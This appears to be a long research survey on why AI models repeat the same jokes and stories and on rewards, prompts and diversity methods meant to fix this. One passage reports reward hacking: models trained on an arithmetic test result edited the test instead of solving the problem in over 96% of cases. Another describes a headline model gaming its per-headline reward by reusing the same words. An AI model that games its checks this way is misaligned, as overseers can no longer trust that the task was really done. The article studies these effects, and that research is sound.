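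Training on surprise also made the headline edits more repetitive. The share of distinct replacement words fell from 22.6% for the imitating model to 20.8% for the model trained on the surprise-and-relevance score. Because the reward was calculated for each headline separately, the model could earn it by putting the same few words into many headlines where they were unexpected, even though a reader would soon find the repetition predictable. All the versions learned the joke about Trump's hair and used it where it didn't fit, changing a "terrorist attack" to a "terrorist toupee".

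### Stories that could pass for human

A collection of human stories shows how often people use a particular tone or kind of plot, which a score for one headline can't show. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) turns such a collection into a reward by training two models together. One writes stories, and the other, a discriminator, estimates the probability that a person wrote a given story. The writing model gets a higher reward when the discriminator rates its story as more likely to be human, and the discriminator keeps training on the writing model's latest stories.

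The team multiplied this probability by a second reward for success at the task:

reward = success (1 or 0) × probability that a person wrote it

The method counts a computer program as successful if it passes a set of tests, and a story as successful if Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picks it over a human-written story for the same prompt. It therefore still needs an AI judge for fiction. A story that loses the comparison gets no reward, however human it seems, and a winning story with obvious machine habits gets very little.

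The discriminator works against repetition because a habit common in the model's stories and rare in human ones gives the model away. If it sees equal numbers of human and machine stories, its best estimate for any feature is

P(human) = frequency in human stories ÷ (frequency in human stories + frequency in machine stories)

Damani and colleagues found an ominous tone in about 10% of human stories and more than half of those by a model trained only on the AI judge's choices. If the model's share is taken as 50%, a discriminator based only on this tone would give an ominous story a score of 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17, and any other story 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. The model would then receive almost four times as much reward for a winning story in another tone. Once it used an ominous tone as often as people do, both scores would be 0.5 and the reward would no longer favour other tones.

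The real discriminator used more than tone, but it didn't see the stories themselves. When the team gave it the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the writer's stories swung between long and short. The team therefore had Gemini summarise each story's plot, style, tone and other broad qualities, and gave the discriminator the summaries instead. This made training steadier, but the reward can't reflect anything the summaries leave out, such as a well-turned sentence.

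The stories were generated by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on 25,000 popular stories from Reddit. Training with both rewards raised its win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Training on the AI judge's choices alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but the resulting stories were the least varied and the furthest from human ones in style. About 30% of them were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

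A penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, like the one in standard GRPO, worked less well than the discriminator. Even at its strongest setting, the model's stories were less like human ones, and the penalty also limited gains in win rate. The penalty compares probabilities token by token, but a story can become relentlessly ominous while most of its individual words remain ordinary.

The discriminator also helped where the success check was faulty. In an arithmetic task, a model could pass by editing the test instead of solving the problem. Models trained on the test result, with or without the drift penalty, cheated more than 96% of the time. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1%, even though a tenth of the example answers contained the same trick. Once cheating became common in the model's answers, the discriminator could use it to tell them apart from the examples.

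When human likeness was the only reward, the stories kept their variety but their win rate barely improved. A discriminator can therefore keep a model from overusing whatever an AI judge likes, but most of the improvement in the stories still has to come from rewarding the judge's preferences. GPT-5.5 both chose the winners and labelled the stories' styles, so these results don't establish how much readers would notice the difference. Even a perfect discriminator would reward the range of stories that Reddit users already write, and it would treat a good idea that none of them had tried as evidence that a machine wrote the story.

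## The view that training itself makes models repetitive

Some researchers think models keep telling the same few jokes because post-training removes variety that the base model had. A missing reward doesn't easily explain this repetition. If these researchers are right, better rewards for creative work would solve only part of the problem, and a reward that favours familiar writing would make the repetition worse.

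### Twenty-five jokes

Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked an early version of ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time. They received 1,008 jokes, because one wording sometimes produced several at once. After they grouped jokes that shared a pun, 25 jokes accounted for over 90% of the total, and the top four for about half. The most common, with 140 appearances, was about a scarecrow that won an award for being outstanding in its field. The joke about atoms that Karpathy was still hearing in 2026 came fourth, with 119.

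All 25 were existing jokes available online. About half of the remaining 99 were altered versions of the same 25, and some no longer worked. In one, a man puts his money in a blender to make time fly, which mixes up a joke about a watch with one about cold hard cash.

That model is long out of date. Jentzsch and Kersting also couldn't test its base model, so their count shows how much it repeated itself but not whether post-training caused the repetition.

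### The same metaphor from different models

Later studies measure repeated ideas as well as repeated wording. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts get a similarity score close to 1 if they mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

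In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page. Asking several models instead of one may therefore add little variety.

It is harder to judge how high these scores are. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests and shared no topic. Jiang and colleagues call this a reference for the scale, not a matched comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Of those pairs, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often,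 so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the raw scores suggest. Neither team collected answers from people, whose metaphors may also be fairly alike.

Schaeffer's team also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, 50 from each, and had another language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and some answers used several images. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so models are less repetitive in general than these figures suggest.

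### A bonus for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed a reason why post-training would have this effect. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process, so raters comparing two equally good answers may lean towards the more conventional one. Zhang's team calls this typicality bias. A reward model trained on those choices then scores conventional text higher than equally good but less conventional text.

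To test this, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating, and used a base model to measure how probable each answer's text was. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. As an answer went from one standard deviation less probable than the other answer to one standard deviation more probable, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference datasets, one of which used GPT-4's choices instead of people's, the preferred answer was the more probable one roughly 54% to 62% of the time.

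The bias looks real, but two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more probable answer may be clearer as well as more familiar, and raters would be right to prefer the clearer one. HelpSteer is also a general dataset, so the bias could be larger or smaller for jokes.

The next step is to work out what a biased reward does to a model. For an answer y, let p(y) be its probability under the base model, and let α be the strength of the bias:

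reward(y) = true quality(y) + α × log p(y)

If q(y) is the answer's probability after training and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model, training maximises the average, over the model's answers, of

reward(y) − β × log(q(y) ÷ p(y))

At the best possible q, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise this average. That is only true if the expression has the same value for every answer. Solving for q gives

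q(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(reward(y) ÷ β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The last step is to put the biased reward into this formula. The bonus becomes e^(α × log p(y) ÷ β), which is the same as p(y)^(α/β), so

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality(y) ÷ β)

If several jokes are equally funny, the final factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Training then raises their old probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. Without bias, the power is 1 and the jokes keep their original proportions. Any positive bias raises the power above 1, so the most familiar joke gains probability at the expense of the others, and a weaker drift penalty raises the power further.

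Suppose the base model has three equally funny jokes, α is 0.6 and β is 0.3. Each joke's probability under the base model is raised to the power 1 + 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 3. The cubes add up to 0.16, so dividing each by 0.16 gives the final probabilities.

| Joke | Base probability | Cubed | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

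The chance that two requests produce the same joke rises from 38% to 64%, although nobody thinks joke A is funnier. For training to make joke C as likely as A, raters without the bias would have to prefer C about 70% of the time. With an unbiased reward, 57% would be enough.

The values of α and β here are only illustrative. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 using two base models, but those figures can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole text. The formula also describes the result of ideal training, and real training usually stops before reaching it.

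### When the range disappears

In one model, about 70% of the total loss of variety happened before preference training began, which is evidence against biased preferences as the main cause. Zhang's team measured how much a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model's continuations of the same poem differed in meaning at each stage of training. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after it had learned to imitate sample answers. Preference training with DPO then roughly halved the remaining variety, to 10.8%.

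*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy from each training stage. The Think version starts by imitating long reasoning traces from two other models. The Instruct version imitates answers from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero version skips imitation and preference training and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meaning in the models' answers, as a share of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

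| Version | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The wider range of examples seems to have helped, because Instruct began its imitation stage from the already narrowed Think model and still recovered some of the lost variety. This suggests much of the narrowing comes from imitating too few sources, particularly other post-trained models. Typicality bias then adds to the narrowing.

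Reinforcement learning reduced variety surprisingly little on average, though it can reduce it a lot on a single task. On school arithmetic, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's variety during reinforcement learning, as it settled on one way of solving each problem. The evidence therefore supports the view that post-training reduces variety, but not that rewards cause most of the reduction.

The loss of variety can also be hard to notice. Think's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's, but much more alike in meaning.

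### How a model loses its voice

Karpathy described the same difficulty to Patel in 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called the models' outputs "silently collapsed" because any single answer looks fine, and the repetition only shows when someone asks the same question ten times. He said ChatGPT has about three jokes. He also warned that training a model on too much of its own writing makes the collapse worse, which is a problem for developers who rely on machine-written examples.

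Karpathy thought developers could probably reward a model for spreading its probabilities more widely, but the model might then start using extremely rare words or making up its own language. He also suspected that laboratories hadn't tried very hard, since most of the tasks they care about don't need varied answers.

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on post-training for the Tulu and Olmo models, blames a broader set of pressures in his Interconnects newsletter post *Why AI writing is mid*. Preference training balances style against helpfulness, clarity and honesty, and style is the hardest of these to measure. Combining many users' preferences suppresses quirks. Rich prose takes longer to read, and companies often pay the people who produce training data by the item, which gives those workers a reason to hurry. Developers also train models to be neutral, whereas Lambert thinks the best writing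 expresses a clear opinion.

These pressures could make prose bland even if raters had no special liking for familiar text. Lambert treats voice as the core of good writing, and thinks nearly all of the style he dislikes in chatbots comes from post-training. He takes base models as evidence that language models can produce great writing, although base models are too unreliable to do so on request. In his view, a model that wrote really well would need an entirely new post-training process, and no company will give up ability in mathematics and code to build one. This is an experienced developer's judgement, and he doesn't report an experiment that separates the causes.

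### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang's team also devised a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes, each with its probability, instead of one joke, and can also tell the model to give only answers with a probability below 0.10. The team reasons that the model favours the most typical reply to a request. When the request is for one joke, that reply is the most typical joke, but when it is for a distribution, the reply is a range of jokes similar to the range the base model learned.

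In one example, a model was given the story opening "Without a goodbye". When asked directly, it kept writing about a woman called Elara who had left her partner, leaving her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, it wrote about an email from a childhood friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method increased measured variety by 1.6 to 2.1 times. After preference training, the Tulu model kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety when prompted with this method, but less than a quarter when asked directly. Human raters also scored how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

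| Task | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for five at once, and asking for probabilities added very little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that asking for probabilities helps. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities within 100 answers when the prompt asked for all of them, and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, at 93.8% against 92.4%.

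The method has drawbacks too. An AI judge rated outputs from the basic version somewhat lower in quality, especially those from smaller models, though larger models avoided this drop with a version that had them reason first. The method may also run out of variety during a long search. According to *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, methods that diversify a small set of answers start repeating themselves long before the person searching has seen enough.

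Researchers disagree about how much prompts can increase variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't fix repetitiveness on their own, but the main change they tested was turning off the model's written reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably increased variety. The less common metaphors about time already appeared in some answers to the ordinary prompt, so a better prompt only had to make them more frequent.

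### Rewarding answers that differ

Developers can also change the reward. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a team led from Meta introduced a method called DARLING, which multiplies two scores:

reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ in meaning

A reward model supplies the quality score. A separate classifier, trained on human labels, predicts whether two answers mean essentially the same thing. In the paper's example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its diversity score is 2/3. The other two jokes each score 1.

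The quality scores below are invented. DARLING computes the advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does.

| Joke | Quality | Advantage from quality alone | Quality × diversity | Advantage with DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug joke 1 | 0.8 | +0.20 | 0.53 | +0.07 |
| Bug joke 2 | 0.8 | +0.20 | 0.53 | +0.07 |
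| Different joke | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.60 | +0.13 |
| Different but poor joke | 0.2 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.27 |

The decent new joke is now reinforced most, while the poor one still loses out. Multiplying the scores keeps a joke from earning much just by being different. But this protection weakens when a model has become very repetitive. If seven of eight jokes are the same and each has a quality of 0.9, each earns 0.9 × 1/7 = 0.13, so a weak but different joke with a quality of 0.3 earns more than twice as much.

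Li's team trained two Llama models on 10,000 ordinary user requests. GPT-4o was the judge for the first measure in the table, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the judge for the second. The third measure is the average number of different ideas in a batch of answers to the same prompt.

| Model | General win rate | Creative-writing rating | Different ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
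| With GRPO on quality alone | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| With DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, original | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| With GRPO on quality alone | 73.3% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| With DARLING | 80.4% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

Training the smaller model on quality alone removed more than half of its variety. DARLING restored that variety and also earned higher quality scores, especially for originality and avoiding cliché. Li and colleagues think the model improved because it explored more kinds of answer during training. However, the quality-only training still divided by the standard deviation, which DARLING did not, so the diversity score may not explain the whole difference.

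AI judges supplied all the quality results, and Lambert reports that many of his colleagues prefer models that score lower on tests of this kind. DARLING compares only answers to the same prompt, so a model could still use one trick across many prompts, as Lange's headline editor did with its joke about Trump's hair. *PRISM* (2026) lists later variations on DARLING's approach, including some that reward rare outcomes and others that add a diversity score for individual tokens or for meaning.

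### Why someone still has to choose

Variety makes a set of jokes more likely to include a funny one, but it doesn't make each joke funnier. Suppose one in ten of a model's jokes is funny. If it produces five unrelated jokes, the chance that at least one is funny is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If it produces five copies of one joke, the chance is only 10%. But someone who picks at random from the five different jokes also gets a funny one only 10% of the time. The extra variety is useful only if a person or a scorer can tell which joke is best. Tikhonov and Ivanov's contest system used a preference model for this.

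The Olmo results support this reply. By one measure, the base model's 16 stories for a prompt were as varied as about 6.9 completely different stories, while those from Think and Instruct were as varied as about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred these two models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero, which had no reward for creative writing, kept almost all of the base model's variety and won only about half of its comparisons. Undoing post-training would therefore restore variety but make the stories much worse. Narrowing can even be useful. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* gives the example of models that produce efficient code more often.

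However, the Olmo judge compared two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalise a model for writing the same story repeatedly. A magazine editor reading a thousand submissions would notice the repetition, even though a single reader might never do so.

Repetition also interferes with training on rewards, as it did with Krishnan and Evans's social-media posts. Even a good judge of comedy would give eight copies of the scarecrow joke the same score, so the model would learn nothing from the scores.

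## The view that taste resists written rules and a single score

Some researchers doubt that a written standard or a single score can fully capture what makes a joke or a story good. This doubt rests on two claims. The first is that people share preferences they can't put into words, so a rubric will always leave something out. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". The second is that audiences want different things, so no single score can suit them all.

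A model could learn what people like from their choices even if they can't explain it, as long as they agree. Pooling more of their choices won't help when they disagree.

### Measuring what a rubric misses

The largest test of the first claim uses decisions people had already made, such as which papers to accept, which stories to upvote and which jokes deserve a prize. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million such judgements across seven fields: code, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They turned these into 42 tasks, each requiring a prediction of which texts people had chosen.

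They then compared three ways of making the prediction. The first uses only programs, which might run a code change against its tests or measure how a story's paragraphs are arranged. The second adds written criteria, scored by an AI judge, such as whether a story's rhythm works when read aloud. In both, a statistical model learns how much weight to give each result. The third is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the texts and people's decisions much as a reward model would be. If this trained model predicts better than the written criteria, it has learned something the criteria don't cover.

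Accuracy here is the chance of ranking a randomly selected chosen text above a randomly selected rejected one, so guessing scores 50%. The share of the preference that could be put into words is

share = (accuracy with written criteria − 50%) ÷ (accuracy of trained model − 50%)

For Reddit stories, this is (66.5 − 50) ÷ (79.2 − 50), or 57%.

| Task | Programs only | With written criteria | Trained model | Share put into words |
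|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Reddit votes | 60.9% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 57% |
| Jokes, Reddit votes | 63.4% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 85% |
| Joke hashtags, picked by a comedy show's staff | 56.9% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 88% |
| Maths answers, accepted by the asker | 59.1% | 63.2% | 64.4% | 92% |
| Maths answers, readers' votes | 57.5% | 64.0% | 68.8% | 74% |
| Code changes, accepted by a project | 55.0% | 63.8% | 69.2% | 72% |
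| Research papers, citations | 69.5% | 72.4% | 88.8% | 58% |

Spangher and colleagues report that at least 85% of the preference can be put into words in code, mathematics, journalism and law, compared with 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. These ranges describe whole fields, and single tasks can fall outside them, as two of the maths and code tasks in the table do.

The table shows gaps in mathematics, even though correctness can be checked, because its maths tasks measure which answers people prefer. They use a question-and-answer site, where the person who asked accepts an answer and readers vote. Programs that checked for correctness hardly predicted which answer would be accepted, scoring at most 55%, because a correct answer can still be long-winded or hard to follow. RLVR has made models better at reaching the right answer, but that is only part of what people value in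 a mathematical answer. Karpathy makes the same distinction when he complains about code that works but is ugly.

### Why jokes were easy to put into words

Spangher and colleagues found humour fairly easy to describe in written criteria, though they had expected it to be one of the hardest fields to articulate. The criteria captured most of what the trained model could predict. Humour was harder to check with programs, which captured only 34% of what the written criteria did across the humour tasks, the lowest figure in any field. The two strongest criteria for Reddit jokes were whether a joke misdirects the listener before a reveal, which fits the incongruity account of humour, and whether people would share it.

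The second of these criteria doesn't explain much. Asking an AI judge whether people would share a joke is close to asking whether the joke will do well, so the judge has to rely on what it has already learned about successful jokes. One of the team's tests suggests that this learning matters a great deal. When the team gave the judge no criteria and asked it only to predict the outcome, it scored 72.4% on jokes, about the same as with the full set of written criteria. On stories it scored 60.7% without the criteria, well below its score with them.

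So the 85% for jokes means that a short description is enough for a judge that has already read a huge number of jokes, which may be good enough for a developer building a reward. It doesn't mean that someone could write down 85% of what makes a joke funny and give it to a person with no sense of humour.

### How much of the gap is real

A gap could appear simply because the researchers missed some criteria. They drew on more than 53,000 criteria from rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and had language models propose more by studying examples. To estimate what they had still missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species remain undiscovered. If most of the latest catch is already familiar, there is probably little left to find:

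value still missing ≈ gain from the last round × new proposals ÷ familiar proposals

For example, if the last round of proposals added 0.3 percentage points of accuracy and 40% of them were new, the estimated gain from further criteria would be 0.3 × 40 ÷ 60 = 0.2 points. This assumes that criteria found later matter less than earlier ones. For Reddit stories, accuracy rose from 60.7% with eight criteria to 66.5% with 144, and the projected limit was 66.8%. Better wording for the criteria added at most five points on any task, and better judges added about three. Together, these gains wouldn't close the 12.7-point gap for stories.

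The trained model might also have gained an unfair advantage by picking up clues unrelated to quality. The team listed 70 such clues for stories, including short paragraphs and blank lines, and removed their influence from the model's score. The model's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 73.7%, still above that of the written criteria. For jokes, removing 58 clues cut its accuracy from 74.7% to 64.1%, below the criteria's 72.1%. The model kept its lead in only three of the 13 tasks tested this way. Spangher and colleagues reply that the test is deliberately harsh, since a longer story may be a better one, and that it leaves the other ten tasks undecided. Even so, the evidence for an unstated part of taste is much weaker for jokes than for stories.

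For stories, posting time and order predicted the votes with 82.9% accuracy, better than the trained model did from the text. When the team added timing to the comparison, the trained model's lead over the criteria shrank from 9.7 points to 3.7. Among stories posted at a similar point in the thread, the lead was 5.7 to 8.9 points. Readers seem to share some preferences that the criteria missed, but the 57% in the table probably overstates how much. The study also had no expert-written rubric, and one written by an experienced editor might do better than the criteria it used.

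To find out what the criteria were missing, two people read 50 texts per task that the trained model rated much higher than the criteria did. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. The team could not turn these observations into criteria that closed more than 2.5 points of the gap, even though the qualities are easy to name. Novelty is especially difficult for an AI judge to assess because it is given one story at a time, whereas the trained model was trained on thousands of stories from the same forum.

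### Choosing stories by rubric

Spangher and colleagues also tested using a rubric to select stories, starting with human-written ones. When the rubric and the trained model ranked different stories first for the same Reddit prompt, readers had preferred the model's top story about 1.5 times as often as the rubric's.

They then had three language models write stories for each prompt and mixed in some human ones. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria gave higher scores for rising tension, a clear payoff and plenty of dialogue, while the trained model gave higher scores for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For one prompt about a necromancer, the story that scored highest of 22 on the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. The trained model's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue, and each method ranked the other's top story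 about tenth.

On average, the trained model's top story ranked higher under the criteria than the criteria's top story did under the trained model. This suggests that a story can satisfy a rubric and still lack what readers like, as when Motwani and colleagues' model earned nearly full marks without writing consistently better stories. But nobody asked readers about these generated stories, and the team didn't train a writing model on either score.

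### Whether AI could ever surpass people

Spangher and colleagues go further and speculate that in tasks such as creative writing "AI may never surpass humans". In their view, some knowledge must stay unstated because putting it into words would destroy it. A joke or a poem can show that the writer and the reader understand each other, and for that purpose who wrote it may matter more than the words. Social groups also keep changing their norms, so no fixed rule can capture them. Their example, taken from the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch, is writing a genuine love letter.

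Their measurements don't support this conclusion. The gap they measured consists of preferences that a language model learned from examples. It shows that written criteria have a limit, and that training on people's choices can get past some of it. A preference that no model could learn wouldn't appear in the gap, because the trained model would miss it too, and the study couldn't distinguish it from random noise. The trained model was also small, and its accuracy on stories was still rising by about three points each time the training data doubled.

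If the love letter's value depends on who wrote it, even a perfect letter by a friend would fail, and rewarding better writing would not help. Changing norms are a more practical obstacle. A reward learned from last year's votes would go out of date, so the developer would have to keep collecting new votes.

The study suggests that a reward learned from readers' choices can capture some of what a rubric leaves out. None of this establishes that AI will surpass people. The trained model still ranked about one in five pairs of stories wrongly, and those were human-written stories, which LitBench's reward model judged far more accurately than machine-written ones.

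### When the gap is a disagreement

Across 28 tasks, the more people took part in a judgement, the larger its unstated part tended to be (a correlation of 0.46). Written criteria did as well as the trained model at capturing an editor's list of the year's best very short fiction, but fell well short on stories that thousands of Reddit users had voted on. Spangher and colleagues think large groups develop shared norms that nobody writes down. But a large group may also contain more kinds of taste, and a vote total doesn't show who voted for what.

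One of their tests separates the two explanations. The team predicted which posts moderators had removed from Reddit communities, including four devoted to books, horror stories and fantasy series. With the same weights for all four communities, the written criteria scored 60.6% and the trained model 88.9%. With separate weights for each community, the same criteria scored between 69.6% and 83.7%. About half of the apparent gap therefore came from communities giving different weight to criteria that were already written down, not from an unstated preference.

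Moderators enforce rules, though, so a removed post isn't necessarily a bad one. In eight other tasks, separate weights didn't help, partly because each set was trained on less data. One of these tasks divided Reddit stories by genre, but readers of the same genre can also disagree. Testing for differences in taste requires a record of each person's votes.

### Seven groups of joke voters

A Japanese comedy site provides such a record. In the Japanese game Oogiri, players give witty answers to a prompt, and the site's users can each cast up to three votes per prompt. Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues (2026), in *Who Laughs with Whom?*, analysed 57,751 votes on 14,389 answers. The votes came from 276 users, each of whom had cast at least 100.

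The team grouped people who had voted for the same answers, giving less weight to answers that nearly everyone liked. This produced seven groups. They then described each answer by 45 features of its language, such as length and punctuation, and 11 types of humour, such as parody or self-deprecation. GPT-5.1 labelled the types of humour, and human checkers judged 85.5% of its labels correct.

The study measured a group's taste by comparing pairs of answers in which one had more votes from that group. Each feature found only in the winner counted as beating each feature found only in the loser. A Bradley-Terry model turned these results into a strength for every feature, with positive numbers for features that tended to win. The study labels the groups C0 to C6, and the table shows four of them.

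| Group | Tended to vote for | Tended to vote against |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Dialogue (+0.49), several sentences (+0.36) | Self-deprecation (−0.61), surreal nonsense (−0.37) |
| C1 | Self-deprecation (+0.61) | Exaggeration (−0.22) |
| C5 | Internet slang (+0.65) | Surreal nonsense (−0.23), very long answers (−0.20) |
| C6 | Surreal nonsense (+0.28), parody (+0.21) | Answers that trail off (−0.83), internet slang (−0.45) |

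Some groups had opposed tastes overall, such as C0 and C6, whose correlation was −0.39. Of the pairs the paper singles out, C0 and C3 had the most similar tastes, with a correlation of 0.41. Most groups still liked wordplay and answers of moderate length.

The seven groups overlap heavily, scoring 0.025 on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly separate ones. Users also voted on only some of the prompts, so two people could land in the same group because they were active at the same time. Because the study used the same votes to form the groups and to describe their tastes, some differences would appear by chance. The study is good evidence that tastes vary, but weak evidence that there are seven distinct kinds of listener. *Humor in Word Embeddings* (2019), an earlier study of how funny people find single words, also found groups with different tastes. It settled on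 five groups, some of which differed in age or gender.

Murakami and colleagues then asked three leading models to pick the funniest answer to each prompt and measured their tastes in the same way.

| Model | Correlation with all users | Correlation with C0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.22 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.26 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.36 | 0.39 |

The models favoured very long answers, varied vocabulary and slang more than users did. Their preferences matched one group's fairly well but ran slightly counter to those of the whole audience, so a developer who used one of them as a judge would unknowingly reward jokes that suit a minority. The negative figures compare the features that models and people favoured among answers that had all received at least three votes, so they don't mean that the models preferred unfunny jokes. On a benchmark built from the same site, *Oogiri-Master*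 (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models came close to humans at judging how funny answers were.

### Ten cards and one player

In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a sentence with the funniest card they have, and the results are often crude. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used 4,947 rounds from an online version in which one person chose from ten cards. Five models from different companies played each round twice, with the cards in a different order each time.

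| Method of choosing | Matched the player |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 10% |
| The five models | 13% to 18% |
| Most popular card, whatever the sentence | 19.1% |
| Statistical model trained on players' choices | 19.8% |

Only one person played each round, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. The best possible score might be far below 100%, which makes 18% hard to judge by itself. But always playing the most popular card did better than every model, even though this method takes no account of the sentence that the card completes. Players therefore share some preferences that the models missed.

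The models agreed with one another in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than any of them agreed with the players. Part of this agreement came from habits unrelated to the joke. DeepSeek's model picked the third card unusually often, and Grok picked the last. Four of the five models picked more jokes about bodies and sex than people did, and all five picked fewer about politics and identity. The position and topic of the cards alone predicted 36% of Grok's choices. A council of AI judges like the one Karpathy imagined would probably share some of these preferences.

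Fettach and colleagues also checked whether there was a close match with some groups of people despite the low average. They found no clear differences by gender, race, politics or country among 824 players, although the sample was too small to detect subtle ones.

### A joke nobody loves

When tastes differ, the joke with the highest average score can be nobody's favourite. Suppose Ana likes dark humour, Ben likes surreal humour and Chloe likes self-deprecation, and each of them scores the same four jokes out of 10. Each might give their top score to a joke in the style they like, while the fourth joke, which all three find fairly funny, gets the highest average.

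| Joke | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark joke | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Surreal joke | 3 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-deprecating joke | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Mild pun | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The pun has the highest average, although each listener likes another joke far more. If these averages were the rewards in GRPO, the pun would have an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. Over many updates, the model would learn to tell puns and stop telling the jokes that someone loved.

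Pairwise votes would give the same result. Ben and Chloe both prefer the pun to the dark joke, and the pun also beats each of the other two jokes by two votes to one. A reward model trained on these votes would rank the pun first.

The pun is a reasonable choice for a speech to all three listeners, but a chatbot usually writes for one person at a time. If it could tell each listener their favourite joke, the average rating would rise from 6 to 10.

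### Rewards for a particular listener

A personalised reward scores a joke for a particular listener. During training, the prompt would include information about the listener, such as jokes they had liked, and a reward model for that listener would score the model's jokes. With Ana's ratings as the rewards, the dark joke gets an advantage of +1.53 and the pun only +0.24. Ben's and Chloe's prompts would form separate groups with their own rewards. The model could then learn to tell different jokes to different people instead of one compromise to everyone.

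The easiest way to do this is to describe the listener to an AI judge. When Murakami and colleagues told Gemini to judge as a 45-year-old woman, its correlation with group C0 rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Telling it to judge as a 20-year-old male student raised its correlation with group C3 from 0.10 to 0.34. The effect was weaker for GPT-5.1 and Claude. Nobody knows the real ages or genders of the people in either group, so the descriptions changed the judges' scores but can't be read as accurate accounts of the voters. Zhou and colleagues found that personas hardly helped with New Yorker captions, and they argue that developers should collect preferences from particular groups and individuals.

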